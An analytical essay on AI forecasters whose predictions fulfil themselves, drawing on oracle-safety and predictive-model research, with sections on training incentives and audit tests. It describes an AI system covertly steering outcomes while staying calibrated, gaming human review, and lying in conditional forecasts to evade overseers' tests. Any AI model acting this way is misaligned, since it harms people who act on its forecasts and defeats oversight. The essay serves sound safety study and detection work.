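Besides a probability, most forecasts have a wording, a time of publication and often an explanation, all of which affect how people react. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an AI oracle (a system that only answers questions) with much freedom in phrasing may well choose a phrasing that turns its answer into a self-fulfilling prophecy.

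To include the wording, write the reaction function as f(p, m), where m is everything in the message apart from the probability p. An answer is then self-confirming if f(p, m) = p. Take the bank whose only stable point was 70%. Its reaction function has a slope of 0.2, well below the level at which a second stable point could appear. Now suppose the newspaper can add a sentence. If it explains that the state insures most deposits, readers calm down and the reaction becomes

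f(p, calm) = 0.5 + 0.2(p − 0.5),

so a forecast of 50% comes true. If it lists banks that failed after similar losses, the reaction becomes

f(p, alarm) = 0.85 + 0.2(p − 0.85),

so a forecast of 85% comes true. With no added sentence, 70% still comes true. Both sentences could be factually correct.

The bank now has three self-confirming answers instead of one, although the slope never rises above 0.2. The guarantee of a single stable point holds for each wording separately and does not cover a forecaster that also chooses the wording. An audit that checked only the accuracy of the printed figures would pass all three.

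Timing works the same way. If the newspaper publishes its forecast on a Friday evening, officials have the weekend to prepare before branches open, while a forecast published on a Monday morning can start a queue within the hour. Each publication time has its own reaction function, and possibly its own stable point.

A prediction can also work partly as advice, by changing what people think of doing. One example from forum discussions of self-confirming predictions is the owner of a profitable company who asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If it predicts zero, she may conclude that the business is doomed and close it. If it predicts a hundred times the usual profit, she may search her projects for the one gamble that could earn that much and put all her money into it.

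When a question asks the forecaster to name something, the choice of name may settle the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, discuss an oracle that has to say which stock will do best. If investors rush to buy the stock it names, their buying may make that stock do best. They consider questions worst when an oracle can make an unlikely answer likely just by giving it, because it is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". A question is safer in this respect if the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still best after people hear the oracle's answer.

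A forecaster needs a much better model of its readers to exploit wording than to exploit a basin boundary. It has to predict the effect of each phrase and can't leave the rest to later corrections. Its editors can also read what it wrote, but readers may find nothing suspicious in a calm or alarming paragraph if every statement in it is correct.

### How much choice does this give?

If k answers to a question earn the same score, a forecaster that picks one of them has log₂(k) bits of choice. The tie between 10% and 90% gives it one bit. If an oracle is asked which of twenty stocks will do best, any stock it names would then do best, and all twenty answers would earn the same score, the oracle has about 4.3 bits. Bits add across questions, so ten two-way ties give ten bits, or 1,024 combinations of accurate answers.

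Armstrong and O'Rourke use the same measure to explain why individually safe answers may be dangerous together. Suppose overseers are confident that no 5-bit message, chosen from a list of 32, can do harm. To answer a question with 1,024 possible answers, they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Each half-answer is on the list of safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. A single oracle that optimizes its reward across several questions poses the same problem, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require the oracle to optimize only the reward for its next answer.

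That requirement addresses plans in which one answer depends on another. A forecaster with a consistent bias needs no such plan, because it can answer each question separately and always lean the same way. Suppose 100 banks have depositors like those in the first example, and an honest newspaper's starting forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Its forecasts then settle at 10% for about 60 banks and at 90% for about 40, so it can expect about 42 runs. A partisan newspaper that always picks 90% can expect 90 runs, and one that always picks 10% can expect 10. All three newspapers are calibrated once their forecasts have settled.

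The number of bits limits how many different outcomes a forecaster can select among, but it doesn't measure how much harm the choice can do. One bit moves a bank's chance of a run by 80 percentage points in this example, but it would move it by only 2 if the two self-confirming forecasts were 50% and 52%. Overseers have to work out separately how bad the worst outcome is.

### Does human review keep out the bad ones?

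People don't have to act on every forecast they receive. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which discusses using large language models to predict the world, considers whether this protects them. In one of its examples, a model forecasts a stock's price for people who trade on its forecasts. If the model has information about how they use its output, it could predict a decline that then happens because the prediction causes a sell-off.

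Hubinger and colleagues argue that human review doesn't ensure that self-confirming forecasts are good, because a forecast only has to look good to pass. People would probably refuse to carry out a plan that was forecast to end in catastrophe. A forecast that reviewers reject cannot make itself true, and so a search for self-confirming forecasts favors futures that reviewers will like. They doubt that people are good at judging complex and unfamiliar futures.

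How much this matters depends on how many candidates the model has. Suppose one self-confirming forecast in five is really good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If the model proposes forecasts without regard to how good they are, a forecast that passes review is good with probability

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%.

Review has raised the share of good forecasts from 20% to 69%, which is a large improvement. But a partisan that wants a bad outcome, and can predict what reviewers will approve, needs only one bad forecast that passes. If reviewers judge each forecast independently, its chances are:

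| Bad self-confirming forecasts available | Chance that at least one passes review |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 44 | 99% |

The argument of Hubinger and colleagues is therefore strong for long written forecasts about distant futures, where the model has many candidates and reviewers struggle to judge them. It is weak for a single probability of a bank run, because any reviewer can see that 90% is worse than 10%, and wording can't disguise this. But the reviewer has to know that a forecast of 10% would also come true. A reviewer who took the 90% as a fact about the bank would see no reason to withhold it.

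Hubinger and colleagues add that people may bring about a future that everyone recognises as bad, because each of them gains by acting on the forecast. Suppose a depositor pays a £100 fee to withdraw early but loses £200 if the bank fails while her money is still there. If the newspaper forecasts a 90% chance of failure, staying costs her £180 on average, so she withdraws. All the depositors would be better off if they stayed and the bank survived, but none of them can bring that about alone. Readers who fully understand this may still make a published forecast come true, so review has to happen before publication to prevent it.

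### How often would a partisan have this much power?

Most forecasts have too little influence for a partisan to do much with them. Where f has a slope below 1 and the wording is fixed, only one forecast comes true, and a partisan can move away from it only as far as overseers tolerate errors. If the slope is a constant s between 0 and 1, and overseers tolerate an error of e, the partisan can shift the true probability by at most

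e × s / (1 − s).

With a tolerance of two percentage points and a slope of 0.2, the outcome can shift by up to half a point. Across 1,000 banks, that would cause about five extra runs, a real but small harm. With a slope of 0.9, the same tolerance allows a shift of up to 18 points. The danger is therefore mainly in the minority of questions where people follow the forecast closely.

The forecaster must also know the direction in which people will react. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) examines how likely the predictions of a recognised oracle with significant market influence are to negate rather than fulfil themselves. If traders bet against a forecast of rising prices, a partisan that wants prices to rise will push them down by predicting a rise. A partisan that misjudges the direction gets the opposite of what it wants and a poor forecasting record.

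If readers distrust the forecaster, the slope of f is lower, which can remove the extra stable points. But readers mostly learn whom to trust from past accuracy, and a partisan that stays near stable points is accurate. Readers would therefore follow it more closely, which would increase its influence over later questions. Distrust is a better defence against a new forecaster, or one that has often been wrong, than against a partisan that steers carefully.

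Competition from other forecasters dilutes a partisan's influence, as in the prediction market with many small traders. Suppose readers respond to a weighted average of all published forecasts for the first bank. If every other forecaster publishes 10% and the partisan publishes 100%, the partisan needs more than 55% of the weight to lift the average above the boundary at 60%. If the others publish 58%, the partisan needs less than 5%. Competition therefore protects banks far from a boundary much better than banks close to one.

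The competitors also have to be independent. Ten newspapers that use the same AI system may all lean the same way and so have the influence of a single large forecaster. Hubinger and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model infers that similarly trained models will probably make similar predictions. It could then choose a forecast that comes true when all of them make it, even if its own forecast alone would have had little effect.

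The objection that a preference must come from somewhere is harder to settle. All three routes assume a forecaster that already favours some outcomes, and a system without such a preference would break ties between stable points by accident, in no consistent direction. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect such patterns to be rare among the predictors training could start from, and they propose a training method that does not directly reinforce these patterns, because it never rewards a prediction for its consequences.

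A partisan can choose either 10% or 90% for the first bank without underestimating anything, since both forecasts are accurate. But in the design of Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if the estimated risk is too high. To get the 90% forecast past this check, the partisan would have to understate the danger of publishing it, and do the same for every other bank. These errors would be extremely unlikely to occur together if each had to arise separately. But a single preference for bank failures could produce all of them, so the number of errors alone doesn't show how rare such a predictor would be.

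## Would training produce a forecaster that steers?

A partisan forecaster needs a preference about outcomes, but that preference can arise without anyone intending it. Developers reward forecasters for their scores, and steering can raise a score, so training might teach a forecaster to steer even if its developers only want accuracy. Whether it does depends on the training method as well as the reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this in early experiments with very small learners.

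### Incentives that a learner doesn't act on

Krueger and colleagues ask three separate questions about an incentive:

- It is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance.
- The training method reveals it if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn the behaviour more often than chance would explain.
- The learner pursues it if it actually behaves that way.

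In their terms, an incentive is "hidden" when it is present but the learner behaves as if it weren't. Such an incentive does no harm while it stays hidden. It is nearly the opposite of a hidden objective, which the forecaster does act on.

In the example of the bank whose only stable point was 70%, any newspaper that the depositors read has an incentive to print 76.7%. A learner with a stop-gradient still settles at 70%, because its adjustments leave out its own influence. Krueger and colleagues worried that developers might not know which feature of their training was keeping such an incentive hidden, and might reveal it by making a change that looked harmless.

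### A prediction test and a game

The first experiment was a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step, the learner predicted two random numbers, A and B, both centred on zero, and its loss was the squared error. Whenever it predicted more than 0.5 for B, the next A was exactly zero instead of random. Suppose A and B otherwise have a variance of 1. If the learner ignores its effect on A, its best prediction is zero for both, which gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. If it instead predicts zero for A and just over 0.5 for B every time, its average squared error is about 1.25 on B and zero on A.

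Ordinary gradient training passed this test. Each update moves the prediction for B toward the latest value of B. The easier A arrives one step later, and the calculation doesn't connect it to the earlier prediction.

Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, often failed. At fixed intervals, this method replaces the worst fifth of learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. If a learner's prediction for B happens to rise above 0.5, A becomes easier for it to predict, so its error falls and the method copies it. This happened even though the loss and the way each learner learned were unchanged. Failures were more common in larger populations, which contained more outliers, and when the method replaced learners more often.

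The second experiment was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more in the current round but lowers the next reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it was supposed to defect. They wanted it to be short-sighted because a learner that ignores the future gains nothing by changing the data it will see later. A learner failed the test if it mostly cooperated.

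Plain reinforcement learning passed, and population-based training again often failed. It could fail even when it compared the learners after every round, using only one round's rewards each time. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it was exploiting a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its current reward tends to be higher. A new defector earns ½ in its first round but −½ in every later one, while steady cooperators earn 0.

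To check this explanation, they tried Q-learning, which here means keeping an average of the rewards from each action and usually choosing the action with the higher average. This setup has no population of learners to select between, yet in 3 of 5 runs the learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, only 10 failed in this way, and every run began with an invented memory of a defection that earned a low reward and with the previous move set to cooperate. Without that start, the learner always ended up defecting. The failures still show that a learner can sacrifice current reward for higher reward later, even when no part of the procedure accounts for future reward.

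### A simulated news site

The third experiment, which was closer to a real product, simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each reader would click, and the site listed the most likely one first. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked the top article became more likely to return. The network could therefore become more accurate either by learning what readers liked or by ending up with readers who were easy to predict.

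Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. When Krueger and colleagues compared the two methods at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift only above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners could exploit the effect.

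The researchers built the simulated readers to change, so the experiment can't show how much real readers change. It does show that selecting learners for accuracy can increase the drift, but the results held up only when the mix of readers shifted faster than their interests did. The 60% threshold is also specific to this simulation. But if stronger learners generally exploit such effects more, a weak forecaster's good behaviour is little evidence that a strong one would behave well.

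### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping, which trains the learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each one to a different copy after every step. If a learner makes its surroundings more predictable, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that made the change.

In the prediction test and the game, rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, and none of the Q-learners ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every round, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't work on the news site. The copies drifted apart as their readers changed, so a network that suited one copy could be a poor fit for the next. Rotation made no clear difference to the drift with population-based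 training, and it mainly hampered learning without population-based training.

Rotation also requires several copies of the environment that don't affect one another, and a national election has only one. More fundamentally, in all three experiments a prediction changes later data, so the learner benefits only on later steps. A published forecast of a bank run, however, changes the outcome it is scored on. Making the forecaster short-sighted or moving it to another bank afterwards doesn't remove this incentive, because the forecaster benefits on the same step. The incentive then depends on whether the training method gives a forecast credit for the outcome it caused.

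### How developers train forecasting models now

Reinforcement learning can give such credit. The model tries several answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely, whatever the reason for the reward. If a forecast scored well because it changed the outcome, training would reinforce it just as it would a forecast based on a good analysis of the bank.

Several groups have recently trained language models this way to forecast real events, mostly on questions whose answers were known before training began. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 100,000 past questions, 90% of them synthetic. Its best system, which combined seven runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better) on recent questions, and much larger models did significantly worse.

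In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. For each question, the model saw only articles from before a cut-off date, gave a probability, and received its logarithmic score as a reward. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

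When a model is trained on events that are already over, its forecasts can't change the outcomes. The reaction function is therefore flat, and f′(p)g(p), the part of the incentive that rewards influencing the outcome, is zero. Since this training creates no incentive to steer, changing the method would not reveal one. Turtel and colleagues describe the outcomes as "independent of the model". They also note that they did not evaluate feedback loops after deployment.

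The training data for a model like this doesn't include the effects of its own forecasts, so its first published forecasts of bank runs may be wrong once people act on them. The model may still have learned a good deal about how people react to forecasts, because old news articles describe reactions to polls and market predictions.

Training on past questions might not remove a preference about outcomes that the model already had. If the model couldn't distinguish training from deployment, it might try to steer during training. That would lower its score, because its forecast would have no effect on the outcome, and so training would discourage steering. But a model that could tell the difference would have no reason to misreport until its forecasts could affect outcomes, so it would lose no score during training.

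Other developers train on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites, then filters and resamples them to about 500. At 20:00 the model searches the web and gives a probability for each event. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Successive rounds improved accuracy, probability scores and calibration in three open models, but a careful partisan would also do well on all of these measures.

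Forecasting live questions doesn't by itself give a model influence over the outcomes. One question in *FutureWorld* is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, and no forecast can change that. The system stores its forecasts until the outcomes arrive, and training would work just as well if nobody read them. An incentive to steer outcomes would appear only if people acted on the forecasts while training continued. Han and colleagues also describe a live system from UniPat AI that grades the model's reasoning against a rubric. Its reward doesn't depend on outcomes, so the model gains nothing by changing them, though it might learn to write whatever the grader scores highly.

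### When a forecast affects its own reward

If an operator publishes a model's forecasts and keeps training the model on the outcomes, whether training rewards steering depends on which forecasts the training method compares. Turtel and colleagues have a model make four forecasts for each question and score all four against the same outcome. Training then makes forecasts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. They use this comparison to reduce the effect of chance, but it could also affect whether training rewards steering.

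Take the patients with fast-growing tumours who get radiotherapy only if their predicted survival is above 30%. A model sometimes forecasts 40% survival for them and sometimes 20%. Doctors see one forecast for each patient, act on it, and so make it come true. The expected quadratic scores are:

| Forecast that doctors see | Score of a 40% forecast | Score of a 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.52 | 0.44 |
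| 20% | 0.60 | 0.68 |

If training compares several forecasts for the same patient, as in Turtel and colleagues' method, it compares scores within a row. The forecast that doctors saw then scores 0.08 better than the other, whichever one it was. The model gradually settles on the forecast that doctors see more often, so the result depends on chance early in training, as it does under ordinary retraining.

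If training instead scores only the forecast that doctors saw and compares it with those for other patients, the scores being compared are 0.52 and 0.68. The 20% forecast always scores better, so training pushes the model toward the forecast under which more patients die. This happens even if the model doesn't understand radiotherapy.

Comparing forecasts within a group also removes most of the reward for exaggeration. When the newspaper prints 76.7% and the true probability becomes 71.3%, a rival forecast closer to 71.3% scores higher on average when both are judged on the same outcome. This comes from a calculation for simple cases, not an experiment, but it suggests that two training methods with the same scoring rule could differ greatly in whether they teach a forecaster to steer.

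### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues propose keeping the consequences of deployed answers out of training. In their proposed system, Scientist AI, a predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a broad set of prior beliefs on those records. Most text enters the records as "this source claimed that", so the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them.

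The predictor also learns to answer questions about the effects of its own forecasts. For the first bank, it should give a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper prints 10%, and a 90% chance if the newspaper prints 90%. Each of these questions has one right answer, so an accurate predictor doesn't have to select among equally accurate answers. Code outside the predictor selects which figure to publish, using criteria that people can audit.

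Bengio and colleagues call their main requirement for training consequence-invariance. Informally, nothing in the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its released answers do, or what anyone expects or wants them to do. This covers the loss, how training updates the model, and the choice between saved versions. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences.

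The formal version uses shuffles of the future. A shuffle σ exchanges possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability, for example by swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle and every question about y given x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The Bayesian posterior has this property because it depends only on the records and the prior probabilities, and a shuffle changes neither. An imperfect predictor may lack it, so Bengio and colleagues require the training process to treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. A step from one predictor to another must be exactly as likely as the corresponding step between their shuffled counterparts.

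One of their examples has a range of stable points. A counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and any published probability of an upward move between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. A partisan could drive the counter toward 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated.

A consequence-invariant predictor can't follow this rule because up and down are interchangeable. If it forecasts 75% when the counter is at 4, it must forecast 25% when the counter is at −4, which pushes the counter away from 10. From a start at 0, the counter would be as likely to head for −10 as for 10. But the predictor could still hold the counter near 0, because swapping up and down leaves that target unchanged. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist,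 which they leave as an open question.

### How rare are dangerous predictors?

A real training run stops before the predictor matches the posterior exactly, and it might stop at a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, would make some specified harm too much more likely than releasing nothing. (They measure the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and the designer sets the limit.) They then group predictors with similar training losses and define two quantities:

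- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training.
- C is the most by which training multiplies that share within any group.

At every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors within each group is at most C × R, so the average over all groups is too. This proof is short, but showing that C and R are small is hard.

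Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before a chatbot does serious harm. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. As with the bank failures, one preference could produce all the errors, so the figure is weak evidence about the size of R.

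Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training has no signal that favors dangerous predictors. Such predictors could become more common only through an accidental link with something training does respond to, such as the size or direction of an adjustment. The argument seems to depend on whether such links are weak. A good predictor of human affairs has to model people who plan, deceive and pursue goals, so training builds many of the capabilities a partisan would need, without rewarding their use. Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can model agents without being one. They suggest checking whether features visible to training can distinguish dangerous predictors from others with similar losses.

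They also say that C and R can't be computed directly in practice. A search that found many dangerous predictors with similar losses would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim.

The argument also assumes that the prior and the records are neutral, meaning that nobody selected them to push deployment toward some outcome. It further assumes that even the ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment, since many answers that each look acceptable could add up to a large harm. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to cover misuse, hazards that the records don't reveal, honest mistakes, or several predictors that interact. They also don't supply a finished method for turning raw text into suitable records.

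The restriction to coordinated harms matters a great deal for stable points. Choosing 90% over 10% for a single bank takes only one decision, so if a predictor had to make that choice, predictors that chose 90% would not be rare. The design, rather than the rarity argument, protects the bank by taking the choice away from the predictor.

### Do systems retrained on live outcomes qualify?

Bengio and colleagues allow a predictor to learn from what happened after an earlier version was deployed, but only in a subsequent training run, and only if those outcomes are included as ordinary records in a larger dataset. Their argument doesn't cover training a predictor on feedback from its own deployed answers.

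A daily loop like *FutureWorld* rewards the model's own forecasts according to later outcomes, so it doesn't follow this procedure. The difference matters little as long as nobody acts on the forecasts, because they then don't affect the outcomes. If readers respond to the forecasts, the reward depends on those responses, and the system no longer meets the condition. Comparing forecasts for the same question may remove much of the incentive to steer, but Bengio and colleagues' argument doesn't cover that.

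Training on resolved questions is closer to what the argument assumes, but the argument still doesn't fully apply. Turtel and colleagues start from a language model already trained to imitate human writing, and Bengio and colleagues think such imitation can pass on human drives. Bengio and colleagues don't start their own predictor from a pretrained language model, because their safety guarantees rely on training it with enough records that separate observed facts from people's claims. Even if R is small for the predictors they have in mind, it could be much larger for a model with a different training history.

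Meeting the condition doesn't ensure a good outcome. The cancer centre that refitted its survival model never rewarded a model for causing deaths, but it still ended up with the 20% forecast. A predictor that accounted for how its forecasts affect treatment would also report 40% survival with radiotherapy, so doctors could see how much withholding it lowers survival.

An operator can also easily break the condition outside the training run. Suppose the operator gives one hospital a version that forecasts 40% survival and another hospital a version that forecasts 20%. Both forecasts come true, and the operator plans to keep the version with the better score. This is the same kind of selection that revealed the incentive in population-based training, even if neither version ever learned from live outcomes. The 20% version's expected score is better by 0.16, a gap that reaches two standard errors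 after about 42 patients in each hospital. The operator then keeps the 20% version, even though more patients die under it.

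## What evaluation could tell steering from honest forecasting?

An operator who can't be sure that training kept out every incentive to steer has to test the finished forecaster. Krueger and colleagues tested training methods, but here training is over and overseers see only the forecaster's reports. Its calibration record can't show whether it steers, because the record contains only the forecasts the newspaper published and the outcomes that followed. A useful test changes something that stayed the same throughout the record, such as who reads the forecast, which figure they read, or which forecaster produces it.

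The examples below use the bank with stable points at 10%, 60% and 90%, and assume a 40% chance of a run if the newspaper prints nothing.

### Sealing some forecasts and publishing others

A sealed forecast is one that overseers record and later score, but that nobody who could act on it reads. Suppose the newspaper covers many banks like this one. Overseers toss a coin for each bank, tell the forecaster the result, and publish its forecast only on heads. An honest forecaster that starts from 40% and corrects itself ends at 10% when it has readers. The three forecasters then behave as follows:

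| Forecaster | Sealed report | Runs after sealed reports | Published report | Runs after published reports | Expected score when published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| Score-maximiser | 40% | 40% | 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |
| Careful partisan | 40% | 40% | 90% | 90% | 0.82 |

All three forecasters report 40% when nobody will read the forecast, because a false report would lower their score without changing the outcome. The difference in bank runs between the two groups measures the forecasts' influence. In this example the influence is so strong that the honest forecaster's effect reaches two standard errors with about 15 banks in each group.

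But influencing the outcome doesn't show that a forecaster is steering. The honest forecaster moved the chance of a run by 30 percentage points without aiming to. If its first estimate had been 65%, it would have ended at 90%, and its row would be identical to the partisan's. Reporting different figures for the two groups isn't suspicious either, because the true chances differ and an honest forecaster has to reflect that. If it printed 40% for a bank with readers, the chance of a run would fall to 35.5% and its forecast would be wrong.

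Sealing is more useful against a score-maximiser. Suppose the bank whose only stable point is 70% also has a 70% chance of a run when the newspaper publishes no forecast. A score-maximiser reports 70% in the sealed group and 76.7% in the published group, where runs happen 71.3% of the time. Overseers would need about 290 published forecasts for that error to reach two standard errors. An overconfident forecaster would exaggerate in both groups, so the sealed group helps to distinguish it from a score-maximiser. An honest forecaster that misjudges how readers will respond also errs only in the published group, but its errors needn't follow any pattern. Under the quadratic rule, a score-maximiser's error equals its influence times the report's distance from 50%, and overseers can check for that.

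Past records are a poor substitute for the coin toss. Weak banks get high forecasts, so if banks with high forecasts fail more often, either the weakness or the forecast could be the cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how to separate the two by treating the stored forecast as an additional input when modelling the outcome. This can work if the forecasts were suitably randomised or took only discrete values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". It may fail if each forecast was a smooth, fixed function of the bank's details, because similar banks then never received clearly different forecasts.

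*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) describes how a company randomised the order in which customers saw professionals for hire. The experiment showed that position affected customers' choices much less than the company had estimated from its earlier, non-randomised data. An overseer who relied on old records could similarly overestimate a newspaper's influence.

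Overseers could also toss the coin after the forecaster has reported. The forecaster then can't adapt its report to the result, but it still knows that some forecasts will go unread, so an honest report has to average over both cases. If overseers seal one forecast in twenty, the highest report that comes true on average falls from 90% to about 80%. If they seal one in ten, no high report comes true on average, and the only one that does is about 15%. The test therefore changes the choice that overseers want to observe.

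Sealed banks also may not show what would happen without the forecaster. Depositors may remember last month's forecast, or hear that the newspaper printed a high figure for a neighbouring bank. They may also take the missing forecast as bad news. In a hospital, doctors who have used a model for years may reach the same judgments as the model even when they can't see its output. Comparing outcomes before and after the model arrived isn't a good replacement, because the comparison would also include changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes these from changes that the model causes.

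### Asking what would follow other announcements

The coin-toss test compares publishing one figure with publishing nothing. To learn what else the forecaster could have published, overseers can ask it to forecast the chance of a run conditional on the newspaper printing 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%. The answers trace the forecaster's estimate of the reaction function, and the stable points are the figures at which the answer equals the printed probability.

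Overseers then compare the forecaster's actual report with the figure that a neutral rule would select from this curve. One such rule starts from the 40% chance under silence and corrects repeatedly, which leads to 10%. If the three forecasters answer truthfully, they are easy to tell apart:

- The honest forecaster reports 10%, as the rule predicts.
- The score-maximiser reports 100%, although by its own answer this would produce a run with probability 94.6%. Overseers can see the contradiction without waiting for any outcome.
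- The partisan reports 90%, although its own answers show that 10% would also have come true.

A single mismatch with the rule doesn't prove a preference, because an honest forecaster may have started from a higher estimate. The choice of rule matters too, since a rule that picked the stable point nearest to 40% would select 60%. Overseers therefore have to choose the rule beforehand and treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate.

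In this test, overseers can score only the answer for the figure the newspaper prints. If it prints 90%, nobody learns what would have happened had it printed 10%. A partisan can therefore lie in its answers for the other figures without lowering its score.

The partisan's lie can be small. Between 10% and 60%, the true chance of a run is never more than 5.4 percentage points below the printed figure. Suppose the partisan claims that it is one point above the printed figure throughout that range. The stable points at 10% and 60% then disappear from its curve, and the neutral rule climbs from 40% to 90%. The partisan's report then agrees with the rule, and none of its answers is off by more than 6.4 points.

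Overseers could catch this by publishing other figures for a random sample of banks. They would need about 180 banks for the lie to reach two standard errors at 30%, where it is largest, and about 3,600 at 10%, where the partisan claims 11%. They would also be printing figures they didn't believe, and readers who found out might stop trusting the newspaper. The method is useless for a national election, because the same election can't be run twice with different forecasts.

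Even an honest forecaster may give bad conditional forecasts if nobody scored them during training, because it has had little chance to learn from its mistakes. A strange curve is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty.

### Looking for a lean across many questions

One choice of 90% over 10% could be an accident, but the same kind of choice on many questions would be harder to explain. Suppose overseers find 20 questions that each have two stable points with equal expected scores. Before looking at the forecasts, they name the side they suspect the forecaster of favouring, such as the one on which the bank fails. If a neutral rule picks either side with probability one half, independently for each question, the chance of 15 or more picks on the named side is

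(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%.

The numbers in the first bracket count the ways to choose 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 questions out of 20.

An honest forecaster following this rule would reach 15 only about once in 48 tries, while a partisan that always picked the named side would reach it every time. A score-maximiser restricted to these stable points would be indifferent between them, so it would reach 15 only if some habit broke its ties. (If the scores differed, it would always choose the higher one, which is why the questions have to be ties.)

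Naming the side beforehand matters because an auditor who searches for a pattern afterwards will often find one. If either side counts, an honest forecaster's chance of failing doubles to 4.1%. If auditors test ten unrelated guesses about the forecaster's objective, an honest forecaster will fail at least one about 19% of the time.

The assumption of one half is usually wrong. In the bank example, an honest forecaster with evenly spread starting estimates ends at 10% for three banks in five. Starting estimates are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since most banks are sound. The result depends heavily on the true probability:

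| Probability of picking the named side on each question | Chance of 15 or more picks out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 12.6% |
| 70% | 41.6% |
| 80% | 80.4% |
| 90% | 98.9% |

If overseers accused a forecaster of steering whenever it picked the side on which banks survive, and an honest forecaster would pick that side 80% of the time, they would wrongly accuse the honest forecaster 80% of the time. They should estimate, for each question, how likely an honest forecaster is to pick that side. This requires knowing where the basin boundaries and the likely starting estimates lie, and much of that information may have to come from the forecaster under test.

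The same table shows that a mild partisan could easily pass. If the neutral rule picks each side half the time, a partisan that pushes its side's share to 60% still stays below 15 about 87% of the time.

The questions also have to be independent. Suppose an honest forecaster's starting estimates lead to the failure side for 80% of banks in crisis years and 20% in calm years, and both kinds of year are equally common. Overall, each bank has an even chance of ending on either side. But if all 20 questions come from the same year, the chance of 15 or more failures is 40%, compared with 2.1% if the questions were independent.

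What overseers should conclude depends heavily on whether the questions are independent. Suppose they start with a 5% suspicion that the forecaster is a partisan that picks the failure side 90% of the time, and otherwise expect it to be honest. It then picks failure 15 or more times. If the questions were independent and the neutral probability was one half, their suspicion should rise to about 72%. If all the questions came from one year of unknown type, it should rise only to about 11%.

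Even a clear pattern can have an innocent explanation. News reports cover failing banks more than sound ones, so a forecaster that learned from them might start with estimates of failure that are too high and end at 90% too often, even if its objective favored no outcome. Overseers could check whether its sealed forecasts are also too high. If they are, a biased estimate is the more likely explanation, although a forecaster that favors one outcome and plans ahead could bias those forecasts too.

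A partisan with a narrow aim, such as making one particular bank fail, may leave no pattern, because it can follow the neutral rule on the other 19 questions. Suitable questions may also be scarce. If five in a thousand have several stable points, overseers need about 4,000 questions to find 20, before excluding those where the scores differ.

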